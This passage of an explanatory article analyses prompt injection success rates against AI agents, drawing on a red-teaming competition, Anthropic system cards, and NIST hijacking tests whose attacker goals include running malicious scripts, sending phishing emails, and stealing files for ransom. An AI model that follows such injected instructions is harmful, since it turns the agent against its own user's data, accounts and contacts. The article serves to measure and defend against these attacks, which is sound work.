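The ranking of settings by attack success rate also varied between models. The paper claims that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, but it reports a higher rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%). Three models could not process images, so they were not tested in the computer-use scenarios.

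The attackers knew far more than a stranger who leaves instructions on a web page. They read the whole conversation before writing, knew which action the agent had to take, and saw which tools it had already used. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to an attacker who gets a single turn, but that claim is too strong because the rates include every failed draft by every beginner. The much higher rates in "Your AI, My Shell" came from reusing wordings that had already worked, as a real attacker would.

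The competition did not include a chatbot without tools, so it does not compare a model that only converses with one that writes or runs code. The two scenarios scored only on the final answer come closest to a chatbot misleading its reader, but two are too few to support that comparison.

The competition was not entirely independent of the companies it tested, because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. However, participants did not know which model they were attacking. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation contributed to the methods of analysis and receives data from the competition.

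### Developers' own results

Anthropic publishes success rates by setting in its system cards, which are its reports on how it tested each new model. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. In coding, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each goal. The computer-use tests described here used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

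The coding and computer-use tests used different attacks, although VentureBeat described the contrast as what happens when "that same attack" moves from coding to a graphical interface. Opus 4.5 had already reached 0% in the older computer-use test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker in that setting. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 0% in computer use too. The gap between 0% in coding and 78.6% in computer use may therefore reflect the attacker more than the setting.

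The gap had closed by the time of Claude Opus 5, in July 2026. The table gives Anthropic's reported results for four models with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. Each entry shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
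| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |

No setting is reliably the safest. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 5 in coding, but injections succeeded against it eight times as often in a browser. The tests also differ, so comparing results across a row is risky. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario but ten at each browser scenario, where the attacks came from professional red-teamers. In coding, Shade had trained against earlier models, so its attacks were not tailored to Opus 5.

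Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates it similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test, but warns about how it handles malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released two more models, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Opus 5 figures describe a recent model but not the newest.

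The Opus 5 card also compares models from different companies, using 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition with 28 new scenarios. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
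| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic produced these figures for its competitors, as well as all the results by setting, which cover its own models. A company reporting on its own models decides which tests to report and when to replace them. Anthropic has replaced tests that its models had begun to pass too easily, which made its results look worse. The comparison may slightly favour the competitors, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

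### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 4.6 in computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an 86% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. But the measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, lower than the rate predicted for ten.

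The attempts were not independent because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Success in 11 out of 14 scenarios would give a rate of 78.6%, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If every attack failed on three scenarios and the other 11 were equally vulnerable, each attempt on a vulnerable scenario would succeed about 22.7% of the time, for an average of 17.8% over all 14. Ten attempts at each scenario would then succeed at least once in about 73% of scenarios, and no number of attempts would raise that share above 78.6%.

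The results for Opus 5 are more extreme. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. If the risk had been the same everywhere, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about two-thirds of the scenarios. The success rate in the weak scenario was about 7.5% per attempt, 14 times the published average, and no attempts succeeded in the others. A user's risk from this attacker would therefore have depended on how often their agent did something like the weak task.

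An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. The formula is therefore a poor substitute for measuring repeated attempts directly.

### What a zero can rule out

When every injection attempt in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero, because a low enough rate could plausibly produce no successes. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 1.5% for 200 attempts.

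The coding test of Opus 4.6 had more attempts than that. If it used 40 scenarios, as Anthropic's later coding test did, there were 8,000 attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.04%. But attempts on the same scenario are not independent, so it is safer to count scenarios. With no successes in 40 scenarios, the same attacker could succeed within 200 attempts in as many as 7% of similar ones.

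Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards, called auto mode, also had no successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests from this result that the problem might be solved, at least in Anthropic's own products, but also notes OpenAI's admission that injection may never be fully solved. By the same calculation, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

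Even that limit applies only to the attacker used in the test. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had earlier recorded no successful attacks, but the stronger computer-use attacker succeeded in 28% of single attempts and achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts.

### Training models to resist injection

Developers try to lower these rates by training the model itself. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes using reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts a task and receives a reward for good results. Anthropic puts injected instructions into simulated web pages and rewards the model when it recognises them and refuses to comply. Because this training changes the model, every application that uses the model gets the protection without any setup by the application's developer.

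The competition gives some support to the idea that training affects resistance to injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's ability and its resistance, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Which company made a model, and presumably how that company trained it, predicted resistance better than the model's ability did. The evidence is indirect, because no one compared two copies of a model that differed only in their injection training.

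Training seems to remove the easier attacks first. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The remaining attacks can still work widely. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

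Extended thinking helps less reliably. It reduced the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised the success rate of browser attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%.

Training does not stop every injection, so other software has to block the rest. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, the safeguards include probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous action before it happens, so an attack has to get past both. In coding, the probes alone reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%.

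Even so, training can make a model tend to resist injections but can't guarantee that it always will. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

### Early US government tests by goal

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published some of the first government measurements of prompt injection attacks. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injection. The agent encountered an attacker's text while doing an ordinary task in simulated settings such as an office and a bank.

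The institute examined five goals separately:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a login security code to a stranger
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day
- emailing the user's five largest cloud files to a stranger, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand

On average, 57% of attacks succeeded on one attempt, but the rate varied widely by goal. The malicious script had a high success rate, while file theft had a low one, perhaps because it required many more steps. NIST warns against dismissing file theft because of its low success rate, since one success would do far more damage than any number of harmless emails.

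After 25 attempts at each goal, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so even in these early tests some attacks kept failing while others kept working.

The choice of attack made an even larger difference. The strongest published attack succeeded 11% of the time in the simulated office. Red-teamers from the US and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while writing it. The model is now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but a stronger attacker also raised the success rate against Opus 4.5 a year later.

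### Success rates and risk

A success rate is only one part of a risk. The harm an operator should expect over a year is roughly

exposure × success rate × damage per success

where exposure is the number of times an agent reads an attacker's text. In the competition, the tool-use rate was 1.92 times the coding rate. A coding agent that met injected instructions twice as often as a tool-use agent would therefore suffer slightly more successful attacks, despite its lower rate.

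A coding agent can be a greater risk than an assistant even if it reads fewer malicious inputs and follows a smaller share of them. Suppose an assistant reads 100 malicious emails in a year and follows the instructions in 4.82% of them, and each success costs its owner $200 to fix. The expected annual loss is $964. Suppose a coding agent reads only 20 malicious files in a year and follows the instructions in 2.51% of them, or about one every two years. If each success means replacing every key on a developer's computer and checking all recent work, at a cost of $10,000, the expected annual loss is $5,020. All of these numbers are invented except the two success rates.

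Average damage can also hide rare disasters. Most hijacked coding agents might waste a few hours of someone's time at worst, but one with a publishing token could send malicious software to thousands of people.

Exposure is the hardest part to estimate because nobody knows how many web pages, bug reports and packages contain injected instructions, and the share may change quickly if attackers find that injections work. Attackers also don't need a high success rate if they can reach many agents. Anthropic points out that a single malicious text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it. At a success rate of 0.5%, a page read by 10,000 agents would produce about 50 victims on average. The actual number could be far higher or close to zero, because the agents all read the same words and many run the same model.
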